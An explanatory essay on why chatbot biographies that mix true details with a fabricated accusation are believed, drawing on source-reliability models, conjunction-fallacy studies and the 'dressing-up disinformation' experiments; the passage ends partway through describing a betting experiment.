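# Why partially correct facts make fabricated claims about people more believable

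## How a biography can be mostly true and wrong where it matters

People often use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models, to find out about a job applicant, a new neighbour or themselves. The answer can be right about someone's town, work and family and then add something that never happened, sometimes a crime. Researchers usually call such an invention a hallucination. A reader who already knows part of the story will notice that the familiar parts are correct and may therefore believe the rest. Evidence on whether readers do this, and whether it is a mistake, comes from psychology, jury research and computer science.

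An invented example makes the parts easier to see. A man needs an accountant, a friend recommends Ms A, and he asks a chatbot who she is. Broken into separate statements, the reply comes to this:

1. Ms A grew up in Carlisle.
2. She studied economics at university in Leeds.
3. She works as an accountant.
4. She opened her own practice in 2011.
5. The practice has four employees.
6. She lives in York.
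7. Her husband is a teacher.
8. She has two children.
9. She is the treasurer of a rowing club.
10. In 2019 a court convicted her of fraud.

In Ms A's biography, claims 1 to 9 are true, but claim 10 is false because no court has ever tried her. Something similar happened to Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man. ChatGPT got his home town right but falsely described him as the murderer of his children.

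Each line in the list is an *atomic claim*, a short statement carrying one piece of information that someone can check on its own. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scores biographies by atomic claim because whole sentences are too coarse. In the biographies that ChatGPT wrote for the study, a sentence held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported pieces with unsupported ones. The chatbot could easily have combined claims 9 and 10: "In 2019 a court convicted Ms A, the treasurer of a rowing club, of fraud." Someone who checks that sentence by calling the club will hear that she is the treasurer, which doesn't confirm the conviction.

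### Central for whom?

Claim 10 is the *central claim* of the biography, the one that most affects how people judge or treat its subject. The other nine are *peripheral details*, which have little effect on that judgement. The man would hire Ms A just as readily if she had three children or came from Durham, but he will not hire her if he believes she is a fraudster. A score that counts all ten claims equally would give the text a respectable 90% for factual precision, even though the one false claim could close her practice.

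The nine details are peripheral only to some readers. A violent former partner looking for Ms A would care most about claim 6 and little about the fraud conviction. A bank considering a loan to the practice would care about claims 4 and 5, and an adoption agency would want claim 8 to be correct. Whether a claim is central depends on the decision the reader has to make, so it can't be judged from the sentence alone.

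Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, had a language model sort the claims in an answer into vital, okay and less important, based on the user's question. This works well for a question with one answer. If a user asks how many planets there are, a chatbot may write a whole paragraph, but "eight" is the vital part. Biographies were harder to sort, because nobody has established whether a person's occupation matters more than their achievements or their birthplace. The model labelled about 11 claims in 29 vital in answers to open-ended requests like these, against about 4 in 22 for questions with a single answer.

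Claim 10 is central because of what the man will do if he believes it, not because of the wording of his question, which was only "who is Ms A?" An accusation of a serious crime is a convenient test case because it would change the behaviour of nearly any reader, whatever they had asked.

### Support, reliability and calibration

A claim is *grounded* when an identifiable source supports it and that source is about the right person. For example, a 2019 newspaper report about the conviction of a different woman with the same name would not ground claim 10, even though the words would match.

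Grounding also differs from truth. Min and colleagues checked whether a chosen source, Wikipedia, supported each claim, not whether the claim was true. A false figure for the number of employees could therefore be grounded if a careless local newspaper had printed it. A model with no information about Ms A's family might also guess "two children" and be right. The guess would still be a *fabricated claim*, meaning one that a model produced without support, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Suppose that claims 1 to 9 in Ms A's biography all have sources, such as the website of her practice, and claim 10 has none.

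Researchers have not agreed on a term for these false claims. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, cite a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication". Others argue for "confabulation", a clinical term for the false accounts some patients give to fill gaps in their memory, without meaning to mislead anyone. In ordinary English "fabricated" can suggest forgery, but here it does not imply an intent to deceive.

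The man cannot tell from his desk whether claim 10 is true, so whether he believes it depends largely on how much he trusts the chatbot. *Source reliability* is how likely the reader thinks a speaker or system is to say what is true. Szegőfi (2025), in *Gaming epistemic vigilance*, a doctoral thesis on how disinformation gets past careful people, divides this judgement into competence (does the source know?) and incentives (does it have a reason to lie?). A chatbot has no grudge against Ms A and no rival practice to promote, so the man will presumably think mostly about competence, and he has just seen the chatbot get several things right that his friend had already told him. His estimate may still be badly off, because source reliability in this sense is the reader's opinion, and a reader can rate a poor system highly.

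*Calibration* is how closely a source's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain it with a weather forecaster. If it rained on about 80% of the days when the forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain, the forecaster is calibrated at 80%. The same test applies to a chatbot that attaches a percentage to each claim.

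Calibration is useful, but it guarantees less than people tend to expect. Suppose the chatbot had marked each of the ten claims "90% certain". Nine are true, so the marks are perfectly calibrated for this biography, but they are useless to the man because they don't show that the false claim is the one about fraud.

### Three questions that need separate answers

The nine true details may make the man more inclined to believe claim 10 than he would be if the chatbot had given him claim 10 alone. Here, *carry-over* means a rise in belief in a false claim caused by the true claims that accompany it. An experiment can test whether this happens by showing some people the whole biography and others only the accusation.

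If correct details do make a reader more likely to believe the next claim, that may or may not be a mistake. A source that has just been right nine times may well deserve more trust on the tenth, and a reader who ignored a source's record would be a poor judge of sources. But a home town and a job are easy to find out and a criminal record often is not, so getting the first two right may be little evidence that the source is right about the third. An experiment that finds this effect therefore doesn't show that readers are gullible. Szegőfi argues that disinformation can succeed even with audiences who revise their beliefs in a perfectly rational way.

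How often language models write biographies like Ms A's depends on engineering and can change with each new model, while human psychology stays the same. Serious harm requires both that chatbots often mix true facts with invented ones and that readers, who need not be foolish, believe the result. If chatbots almost never invented convictions, people would still be prone to carry-over, but it would seldom hurt anyone who uses a chatbot. If chatbots invented convictions every day but readers dismissed them, the errors would do less damage.

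### Mixing on purpose and mixing by accident

People, including some professionals, have long wrapped lies in truth, a technique Szegőfi calls dressing-up. The communicator surrounds a target claim, which the audience is meant to believe, with dressing claims that the audience will recognise as accurate. The dressing claims need not be reasons for believing the target. Two of Ms A's details may be weak reasons to believe claim 10, since an accountant and club treasurer handles other people's money and so has the opportunity to steal it. Her two children have no bearing on fraud, so if mentioning them makes the accusation more credible, it does so without giving a reason to believe it.

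Ladislav Bittman, a defector from Czechoslovak intelligence, wrote in 1972 that disinformation must "at least partially correspond to reality or generally accepted views". He compared the verifiable facts to a skeleton that operators put in place before adding the false material. Ion Pacepa, a defector who spent 27 years in Soviet-bloc intelligence, held that "a story should always be built around a 'kernel of truth'". He thought this kernel was why some operations lasted and were never entirely discredited, even though they eventually lost momentum.

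This testimony shows what practitioners believed and taught, but it does not prove that the effect exists. Neither man reports comparing an audience that heard the lie alongside true facts with one that heard it on its own, and both had made their careers in the craft they were describing. Pacepa was also explaining a story's survival after the fact, and a story may survive for many reasons, including its audience's wish to believe it. Szegőfi, who quotes both men, knew of no earlier experiment that had tested the tactic directly.

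A chatbot that writes Ms A's biography includes true details, such as the rowing club, because it has information about them. The false claim of fraud appears because the chatbot produced a sentence where it had no information. It did not choose the true details to make the fraud more credible, as a slanderer would. But the man reads the same ten statements that a skilled slanderer would have sent him, and he can't tell from the page which of the two wrote them. He may even be worse off with the chatbot, since he can sometimes recognize slander by the slanderer's motive.

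The difference in origin matters more for how one can respond. Exposing a liar means finding out who wanted the lie told and why. With the chatbot there is no such person, unless someone has deliberately used it to write slander, so it is useful to find out which of the ten claims had a source.

### Why the false claim sounds like the true ones

A language model first learns by predicting the next word across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that nothing in that text is labelled true or false. The model learns whatever has a pattern, such as spelling, which is why spelling mistakes disappear as models grow. But it can't work out a person's birthday from text about other people. The same is largely true of a criminal record. The news contains enough sentences about accountants and fraud to make claim 10 a fluent continuation, but those sentences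 are not evidence about Ms A.

Kalai and colleagues proved that this first stage of training pushes models towards plausible errors even when the training text contains none. They also give a rough minimum error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect the model at this stage to invent at least 20% of birthdays. Famous people are not affected, because their birthdays appear many times. But much of what a user might ask about a private person such as Ms A will appear once or not at all.

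Later stages of training should teach the model to admit ignorance, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in the autumn. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, reports that the problem persists in state-of-the-art models.

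Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that by default makes the model reply that it lacks the information. A second mechanism, which responds to familiar names, switches that default off. This is appropriate for the basketball player Michael Jordan. But the second mechanism can also activate when the name is familiar and the model has no other information about the person, and the model then makes something up.

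Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a related failure in ten open models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones. They measured whether each model leaned towards answering or declining just before the first word of its answer. This lean correlated with whether the question had an answer, but on 27% of the unanswerable questions the models still leaned towards answering, because the parts that favoured declining acted late and too weakly to reverse the effect of earlier parts.

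The man who wants an accountant sees only that "In 2019 a court convicted her of fraud" is stated as flatly as "She has two children". Kim and colleagues count only confident errors like this as hallucinations. They reason that an answer that admits doubt gives the reader a cue to check it, while a confident error gives none.

Developers can change how often a model *abstains*, which means declining to state a claim instead of guessing. Abstention rates vary widely between models. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI reported that its older o4-mini abstained 1% of the time and answered wrongly 75% of the time, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained 52% of the time and answered wrongly 26% of the time. The older model still had slightly more right answers, 24% against 22%, so it would have ranked higher on a scoreboard that counts only right answers.

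## Theories of why true details raise belief in a false claim

The man's friend has already told him that Ms A is an accountant who lives in York and has two children. When he reads the same details from the chatbot, he learns that it got them right, even if he learns nothing new about her. According to the most fully developed theory of carry-over, recognising true details raises a reader's trust in the source, and the extra trust makes its other claims more believable. Other theories attribute the effect to how coherent the story is, how easily it reads, what the reader already has in memory, or a general habit of believing what people say.

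### Judging a source by what it gets right

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) models how much a measurement should count when the instrument may be faulty. The two philosophers applied the same model to human witnesses in a book the following year, and it also fits a chatbot. In this deliberately crude model, a reliable source states a claim if it is true and never states it if it is false. An unreliable source states any given claim with a fixed probability, *a*, whether or not the claim is true. If *a* is 0.5, this is equivalent to tossing a coin for each claim.

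The reader doesn't know which kind of source he has. Beforehand, he gives a probability r to its being reliable and a probability u to the accusation being true. The reply then contains n details that he knows to be true, plus the accusation. If the details have no bearing on whether the accusation is true, there are four possibilities:

| Source | Accusation | Probability beforehand | Chance that the source makes all n + 1 statements |
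|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | True | ru | 1 |
| Reliable | False | r(1 − u) | 0 |
| Unreliable | True | (1 − r)u | aⁿ⁺¹ |
| Unreliable | False | (1 − r)(1 − u) | aⁿ⁺¹ |

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability after new evidence, now gives the reader's belief in the accusation. Multiply the last two columns in each row, add up the two rows in which the accusation is true, and divide by the total for all four:

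belief = u(r + (1 − r)aⁿ⁺¹) / (ur + (1 − r)aⁿ⁺¹)

Suppose the man thinks there is a 10% chance that Ms A has a fraud conviction (u = 0.1). He has no idea whether the chatbot is reliable (r = 0.5) and assumes that an unreliable one tosses coins (a = 0.5). His belief then depends on how many of the details he recognises:

| Details recognised | Trust in the chatbot before the accusation | Trust after the accusation | Belief in the fraud |
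|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.998 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Each recognised detail doubles the odds that the chatbot is reliable, because a reliable chatbot was certain to state it and a coin-tosser had only an even chance. The accusation divides those odds by five, because a reliable chatbot would make it only if it were true, which the man thought 10% likely, while a coin-tosser would make it half the time. On its own, the accusation lowers the man's trust in the chatbot more than it raises his belief that Ms A is guilty. After nine correct details, however, the odds are 512 to 1 in the chatbot's favour, and dividing them by five still leaves them at about 100 to 1.

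Nothing in this calculation connects the details to the crime, so her two children count for exactly as much as her job.

The figure of 0.99 depends heavily on the assumption that a reliable source never makes a mistake. If even a reliable chatbot would accuse one innocent person in twenty, nine correct details would raise the man's belief in the accusation only to 0.69. The assumption also means that if the reply had said that Ms A lived in Leeds and he knew that she lived in York, he would conclude that the chatbot was unreliable and return to his original 10%, however many other details were right. Real readers are probably more tolerant of errors.

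The starting figure of 10% is also high, since few accountants have fraud convictions. If it were 0.1%, the accusation alone would bring the man's belief to only 0.3%, but nine recognised details would still raise it to 51%.

### Which details should persuade

The doubling applies only to details that the man already knows. In general, a detail multiplies the odds that the source is reliable by the probability he gives that detail, divided by a. If he thinks a detail is 50% likely and a is 0.5, the odds don't change. Nine such details would leave his belief in the fraud at 0.25, the same as with the accusation alone. A detail that surprises him lowers that belief even if the detail is true. One that he considers 20% likely would lower it to 0.17.

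In this model, details persuade only people who can recognise them. If the friend had told the man three of the nine details and he was evenly split on the rest, his belief would reach 0.65 instead of 0.99. The belief of someone who knew nothing about Ms A would stay at 0.25. People who knew her well would be the easiest to convince this way, although they might also start with a much lower u because they thought her honest. Szegőfi concludes that deceivers have to know what their audience knows. A detail that is too trivial won't increase trust, and one that seems implausible can backfire.

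How a bad source would have got the detail also matters. A chatbot that was guessing would name Carlisle as Ms A's home town perhaps one time in a hundred, so a reader who recognises Carlisle has good evidence that it was not guessing. But a chatbot can copy Carlisle from her practice's website and still have no information about her legal history. Suppose a chatbot with no information about convictions would still get each of the nine details right 90% of the time. Together, the nine details would then multiply the odds by only 2.6, and the man's probability should end up at 0.41.

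Bovens and Hartmann found that a second positive result from an instrument can make its user *less* confident in a hypothesis. This can happen if the user already distrusted the instrument, a faulty instrument would usually give a positive result anyway, and the results were unlikely even if the hypothesis was true. The second result is then mostly evidence that the instrument is broken. A chatbot that answers every question is a little like this instrument, because the fact that it answered is weak evidence that it had the relevant information.

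### A source that is good at some things and bad at others

So far the man has assumed that the chatbot is either reliable on all ten claims or unreliable on all ten. Suppose instead that the reliability of each claim is independent of the others, as if ten strangers had each written one. A correct home town would then be evidence only that the stranger who wrote that claim is reliable. The man's belief in the fraud claim would stay at 0.25 however many of the other nine details he recognised.

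Carry-over depends on the details and the accusation having the same source, or at least sources whose reliability the reader thinks is connected. The usual advice for confirming a single claim is the reverse, and in most of the cases that Bovens and Hartmann considered, two independent sources are better than one source consulted twice. One source is better only when (1 − r)(1 − a) is more than a half, which means that the reader is distrustful and a bad source would rarely make the claim.

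A language model falls somewhere between one source and ten strangers. The same system produces every claim, but it may have seen Ms A's job many times in training and nothing about her dealings with the courts. The man could allow for this by considering three kinds of chatbot:

- reliable about everything (25% likely)
- reliable about everyday details but tossing a coin about crimes (25%)
- tossing a coin about everything (50%)

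If he hears only the accusation, he should give it a probability of 0.16. Nine details he recognises as true would raise this to 0.25, because they almost rule out the chatbot that tosses a coin about everything. A thousand more would raise it no further, because both of the remaining kinds of chatbot would have got every detail right. To tell those two apart, he would need to know how accurate the chatbot is on claims about crimes.

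The man who reached 0.99 did the arithmetic correctly but wrongly assumed that a source that is right about towns and jobs must be right about convictions. That assumption often works with people, because a neighbour who knows where Ms A grew up and how many children she has may well have heard about a trial. It is much less reliable with a chatbot, which can get her hometown and number of children from a web page.

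People know that expertise has limits. *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2020) gives the example of a carpenter who can advise on types of wood but not on neurosurgery. In the paper's experiments, participants heard several sources make the same claim and then learned that the sources had a common background, such as attending the same poor school. The participants lowered their trust roughly as Bovens and Hartmann's model requires. So people can reason about sources whose reliability is partly connected when someone tells them about the connection, but a chatbot's biography gives its reader no such information.

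### Why uncertainty about the source matters

Other experiments show that people's judgements of source and claim affect each other. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) gave participants short scenarios on six topics. In one, a man called Michael, described as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommended either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough. Participants adjusted their opinion of a source according to how expected its claim was, and gave a claim more or less weight according to how reliable they thought the source was. The source model needs both effects to explain how true details raise belief in a false claim.

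*Dressing-up disinformation* (Szegőfi, Stanciu and Heintz, 2024; also a chapter of Szegőfi's thesis) explores the combination with simulated readers. They reason much as Bovens and Hartmann's do, assuming that a knowledgeable speaker labels claims correctly and an ignorant one labels them true or false at random. But they can hold an opinion firmly or loosely. Two people might both put a speaker's chance of knowing the answer at 50%, one after long acquaintance and the other for lack of information. The second will change their mind more easily.

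The team separated the effect of the assertion itself from carry-over, which is any further increase in belief that the true details cause. The man's belief rising from 0.10 to 0.25 when he reads the accusation alone is an example of the first effect. In the simulations, carry-over was largest when readers were unsure about the speaker's competence and sure that the details were true. It was small or absent when readers already firmly believed that the speaker was knowledgeable. Both effects were weaker when readers were certain that the target claim was false.

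The formula for Ms A gives a similar pattern. If the man is already 99% sure that the chatbot is reliable, the accusation alone raises his belief to 0.96, and three recognised details can add at most 0.04. If he thinks there is only a 10% chance that it is reliable, the three details raise his belief from 0.12 to 0.24. The largest of these gains, from 0.25 to 0.65, comes when he has no idea whether it is reliable. Someone who looks up a stranger on a chatbot is often in this position, because he is sure of a few facts but has little idea how accurate the chatbot is about private individuals.

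Carry-over appeared in the simulations whether readers took in the claims one at a time or all at once. The team also tried two shortcuts that real people might use. In the first, readers changed only the opinion they were less sure of, either about the speaker or about the claim. Carry-over could then be strong, but only if they were less sure of the speaker than of the details. In the second, readers made whichever change disturbed their existing opinions least, and carry-over was more limited.

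Simulations show only what follows from their assumptions, which may differ from what people do. The team also ran experiments with people, but Szegőfi acknowledges that they did not ask participants to rate the source separately, so the experiments could not directly test the prediction about uncertainty. If the prediction is right, a reader's best protection is independent information about the source, which the team recommends.

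### Stories that sound right

An older line of research suggests that details can persuade without any judgement about the source. The chance that Ms A is both a club treasurer and a convicted fraudster cannot be higher than the chance that she is a convicted fraudster, because anyone who is both is also a convicted fraudster. Yet people often rate such a combination as more likely than one of its parts, a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the *conjunction fallacy*. *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, describes a 1981 experiment in which 68% of participants thought Ronald Reagan, then the US president, was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut funds to local governments than to support unwed mothers.

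The usual explanation is *representativeness*, which means that people judge how well a story fits their picture of the person or situation and report that fit as a probability. Cutting funds sounded like Reagan, so it made the whole prediction sound more like him. Professional forecasters made the same mistake in 1982, when they gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a break in US-Soviet relations than to a break in relations alone. Each group of forecasters saw only one of the two predictions, so nobody could compare them. The man can't compare the two versions either, because he reads one biography of Ms A and never sees the accusation on its own.

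Some psychologists describe the process as averaging. If the man gives each of the nine details a probability of 1 and the accusation 0.1, the average is 0.91, and the whole biography looks sound. He should instead multiply the probabilities, which gives 0.1 if the claims are unrelated.

Averaging explains why a biography with one wild claim can look credible, but it doesn't quite explain carry-over. A reader who rates the whole text at 0.91 could still rate the fraud claim at 0.1 if asked about it alone. Averaging produces carry-over only if the reader also accepts or rejects the biography as a unit, which is plausible for someone who only wants to know whether to hire her. Representativeness also makes the content of the details matter. "Accountant" and "treasurer" fit a story about fraud, while "two children" adds nothing to it. In the source model, all three count equally if the reader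 knows they are true.

### Is the conjunction fallacy really about sources?

Bovens and Hartmann argued in their 2003 book that some cases of the conjunction fallacy are not mistakes. Suppose a speaker has a 0.5 probability of being reliable, and an unreliable speaker would make any given claim with probability 0.5, whether or not it is true. If the speaker makes a claim that the listener had thought 10% likely, the listener should now believe it with probability 0.25. If the speaker adds a second claim that the listener had thought 90% likely, the listener should believe *both* claims together with probability 0.33. This breaks no law of probability, because the listener has heard one statement in the first case and two in the second, and the extra statement makes the speaker more likely to be reliable.

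The argument can be tested by adding another claim. A likely one should raise belief in the combination further, to 0.44 with these numbers, making the fallacy more common. An unlikely one should cut belief to 0.08, making the fallacy less common.

Jarvstad and Hahn (2009), in *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy*, tested this on 60 students at Cardiff University, paying each with a chocolate bar. The students read about Bill, an intelligent but unimaginative man, and rated how far they would believe various statements about him. One group of 20 rated a likely statement (Bill is an accountant), an unlikely one (he plays jazz for a hobby) and the two combined. The other groups had an extra statement, either likely or unlikely, in the combination. (Anyone checking the paper's mathematics should know that its first equation has a misprint: the numerator has the prior for the likely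 statement where the prior for the unlikely one should be.)

The fallacy rate was 60% with the two original statements, 60% with an extra likely statement and 45% with an extra unlikely one. The drop to 45% was in the predicted direction, but with 20 people in each group it could easily have been chance. The lack of a rise with the extra likely statement is only weak evidence against the model, because the students did not rate that statement significantly above 50%, and a statement that the listener thinks is 50% likely should not change the speaker's credibility.

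Jarvstad and Hahn also checked how well three formulas predicted the students' ratings of the combinations. The psychologist Robert Wyer's formula from 1976 takes the average of the separate probabilities and their product, then goes halfway between the two. For statements rated 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and the product 0.09, so Wyer's formula gives about 0.30. It had the smallest error:

| Formula | Total squared error | Students correctly sorted into those who committed the fallacy and those who did not |
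|---|---|---|
| Wyer | 1.82 | 57% |
| Bovens and Hartmann | 3.25 | 50% |
| Simple averaging | 3.50 | 62% |

The differences in the last column were not statistically significant, but 50% is what chance would produce. Bovens and Hartmann's formula also got the average result backwards, predicting that students would rate the two-statement combination below the unlikely statement, whereas they actually rated it higher. The test somewhat disadvantaged the model by assuming that every student started with the same trust in the source. Neither of the competing formulas can explain why people sometimes rate a combination of two likely statements above *both* of its parts, because an average never exceeds the larger number.

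*Source Reliability and the Conjunction Fallacy* (Jarvstad and Hahn, 2011), the larger follow-up, gave clearer results. Adding statements again did not change the fallacy rate as the model predicts. The model also predicts that people will commit the fallacy more often when the statements come from a reliable source, but they did not. Jarvstad and Hahn concluded that the model does not fully explain how people judge standard conjunction problems, and their further analyses gave it very little support.

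In one of the 2011 experiments, however, people had to estimate how reliable a source was from how likely its statements were, and their estimates were consistent with Bovens and Hartmann's model. That task is closer to the man's situation than the Bill problem is. The statements about Bill come from nobody in particular, so readers may not think about a source, whereas the man knows that he is reading a chatbot. Overall, the 2011 results count against source reliability as a general explanation of why people like detailed stories, but they count much less against the idea that people trust a source more after it has told them things they already believe.

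### Ease, memory and default trust

People tend to find a statement more believable the second time they see it, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. The dominant explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to take in (*processing fluency*), and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. The colour of the text can also make a statement easier to take in. In one experiment, people judged statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true more often than chance when the colour was easy to read, but not when it was harder to read.

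Nine familiar facts about Ms A could make the tenth statement easier to take in, because the reader already has her and her work in mind. Chatbots also write smoothly whether or not they have any information. But ease of reading may raise belief largely by contrast with text that is harder to read. In one study, repeated statements seemed truer only when they were mixed with new ones, so a biography that reads equally well throughout may gain less credibility from its fluency than one would expect.

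Unkelbach and Rom (2017), in *A referential theory of the repetition-induced truth effect*, offer a different explanation. A statement refers to things that the reader may have in memory, such as a person, a job or a place. The more of these references there are, and the better they fit together, the truer the statement seems. Repeating a statement makes it seem truer because the first reading links its references. They also found that people judged new statements more likely to be true if they shared references with statements they had already seen. Zhou and Ding (2025), in *Repetition increases the perceived truth of inferred statements*, report that repeating statements also makes the statements people infer from them seem truer.

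This theory applies to Ms A because claim 10 is new to the man but refers to someone about whom he has just read nine coherent facts. On this theory, facts about a different accountant should do less to make claim 10 believable. The facts must also fit together, whereas in the source model the reader only needs to know that they are true.

Timothy Levine, who studies deception, proposes that people don't normally assess what they hear. In his truth-default theory, set out briefly in IAI's *When to believe lies*, people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, such as a motive to lie or a statement they know to be false. Checking everything would make communication unworkable, and most people are honest most of the time. The theory can explain carry-over only if we also assume that an accusation on its own might arouse suspicion and that ordinary true details around it make suspicion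 less likely.

Szegőfi objects that something has to notice the suspicious statement, so a reader's vigilance can't be switched off by default. The objection is only partly convincing, because a reader might keep a simple check always running and save careful scrutiny for statements that fail it. In *Lie–truth judgments*, Levine and Street compared truth-default theory with a Bayesian account of how people detect lies and found that the two predict much the same behaviour in many situations, despite proposing very different mechanisms.

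Szegőfi also mentions the possibility that people treat a long message as a sign of expertise. If so, nine false details would help the accusation as much as nine true ones.

These theories come apart if one changes the order of the statements, makes the added ones implausible or has a different speaker supply them. Szegőfi and colleagues varied all three in their experiments for this reason. Most of the theories were not designed to explain carry-over, so several entries in this table are inferences that their authors might dispute:

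| Theory | Details come after the accusation | Added statements are implausible | Another speaker supplies the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | Same carry-over, if readers revise earlier judgements | Belief falls | No carry-over if the speakers are independent |
| Averaging | Same | Belief in the whole text falls | Same |
| Fluency | Weaker | Belief may still rise, if they make the topic familiar | Same |
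| Referential theory | Same, if readers judge after reading everything | Little or no rise, unless they fit together | Same |
| Truth-default theory | Weaker | Suspicion, so belief falls | Same |
| Length as a sign of expertise | Same | Belief rises as much as with true details | Weaker, since each message is shorter |

The first row has a condition because the order of the details might affect a reader's judgment, even though the formula doesn't account for it. If a reader settles on 0.25 when he reads the accusation and never reconsiders it, later details won't change that figure.

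Changing the speaker is the most informative of the three tests. Suppose the friend tells the man all nine facts about Ms A, and the chatbot then only accuses her of fraud. The man has the same ten statements in mind as before, equally familiar and equally consistent with each other. If fluency or memory produces carry-over, he should still find the fraud more believable than someone who knows nothing about her would. Under the source model, the nine facts raise his trust in the friend but not in the chatbot, so his belief in the fraud stays at 0.25.

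## Experiments that place true statements beside false ones

The team that simulated readers also ran three experiments with 817 real participants. *Dressing-up disinformation* reports the results, and its January 2026 version is still a preprint. The team preregistered all three experiments, meaning it recorded its plans before collecting the data.

Participants read short texts on art, health, biology and history. The target claim in each text was a false statement that people tended to doubt, and the team changed what stood around it. An invented set about octopuses shows the pattern:

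- accurate statements: an octopus has three hearts, and its blood is blue
- implausible statements: an octopus has a backbone, and it breathes through lungs
- target claim: some octopuses live for fifty years

Some participants saw only the target claim. Others saw it with the accurate statements, or with implausible statements of similar length. They first read the whole text without any question. Then they saw it again with the target claim underlined and rated how accurate that one claim was, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 6 (completely accurate). Szegőfi's thesis gives these averages, the last two of which come from a later experiment with two speakers:

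| What the reader saw | Average rating of the false claim |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2.69 |
| Accurate statements, then the claim | 3.33 |
| The claim, then accurate statements | 3.34 |
| Implausible statements, then the claim | 2.57 |
| Accurate statements from another speaker, then the claim | 2.41 |
| Implausible statements from another speaker, then the claim | 2.39 |

Accurate statements raised the false claim's rating by 0.64 points, or about 0.4 of a standard deviation, which psychologists would call a small to moderate effect. The higher rating, 3.33, is still below the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so the average reader still doubted the claim, but less. Converting the scale so that 1 becomes 0% and 6 becomes 100% gives a rise from 34% to 47%. Ratings are not probabilities, but the comparison suggests that people react much less sharply than the idealised reader in Bovens and Hartmann's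 model, whose belief rose from 25% to 65% after three recognised details.

The implausible statements didn't help at all, so people were not simply taking a longer text as a sign of expertise. Extra detail alone may still make a claim slightly more believable. In *Narrative elaboration makes misinformation and corrective information regarding COVID-19 more believable*, false statements scored 27.86 for believability with narrative elaboration and 26.66 without it. True statements without elaboration scored 45.01, so the gain was much smaller than the gap between true and false statements.

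The source model predicts that implausible statements should lower belief in the target claim, but the drop from 2.69 to 2.57 was too small to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence against the model, because a reader who stops trusting a speaker goes back to what he thought before the speaker said anything. People already thought these claims unlikely, so their belief could not fall much.

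The team also tested whether the accurate statements worked as arguments for the false claims. Having three hearts, for example, might suggest that octopuses are unusually hardy, which would be a weak reason to think they live long. Other participants saw the same accurate statements with the opposite of each target claim (in the invented set, "no octopus lives for fifty years"). Ratings rose again, by 0.83 points. The same facts cannot be evidence both for a claim and for its opposite, so something other than argument must have made both more believable. Since the opposite of a false claim is true, accurate statements evidently help true claims too. A reader sensibly judging how far to trust a source would respond in the same way.

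The 2.69 rating for the claim alone may be slightly too low. Before the main comparison, the team had people rate each statement separately and kept only six of its 12 sets, partly because their target claims had scored below 3. The methods section of the thesis describes random assignment to three groups, but the supplementary material suggests that the ratings used for this selection also served as the baseline. If so, some claims were kept because they happened to receive unusually low ratings, and part of the rise to 3.33 is an artefact. The larger gap of 0.76 between 3.33 and 2.57 isn't affected, because both ratings come from people who took part after the selection.

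### When someone else supplies the facts

In the second experiment, 78 people read the same six sets as conversations. One speaker made the accurate or implausible statements and the other made the false claim. The accuracy of the surrounding statements no longer made a difference. The false claim scored 2.41 with accurate statements and 2.39 with implausible ones, and the data were about nine times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

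This is the team's most important result for explaining carry-over, because the source model predicts that accurate statements from another speaker won't make a false claim more believable, while theories based on fluency or memory predict that they will.

However, the experiment was small, and the conversation format may have affected the answers. When one person states three sound facts and the other responds with something dubious, a reader may think they are disagreeing and side with the first. That could have cancelled out a gain from fluency. Comparing 2.41 with 3.33 also means comparing these 78 people with the participants in the earlier experiment. A version in which two people write separate notes on the same subject, without replying to each other, would be more convincing.

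The team did not measure trust, so the rise in trust that is supposed to produce carry-over also remains an inference. Other researchers have shown that trust in a source can have a large effect when readers have an obvious cue to it. In *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility*, people rated false headlines 3.94 for reliability when they came from invented sources that looked credible, and 2.43 when they came from invented sources that did not. The difference is about one and a half standard deviations, nearly four times the gain from accurate statements in Szegőfi's first experiment. The materials and scales differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a few correct facts build much less trust than a source that looks credible.

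### Betting on a false claim

People who answer online surveys for small payments may not think hard about whether a statement about octopuses is true. If this carelessness caused the carry-over, paying people to be accurate should remove it.

In the third experiment, Szegőfi and colleagues gave 296 people 10 pence for each text and let them bet any of that money on the target claim being true. A correct bet paid three times the stake. Participants had 35 seconds for each text, enough to read it but not to look up the answer. They bet on 64.5% of the claims that appeared alone and on 70.1% of those that appeared with accurate statements.

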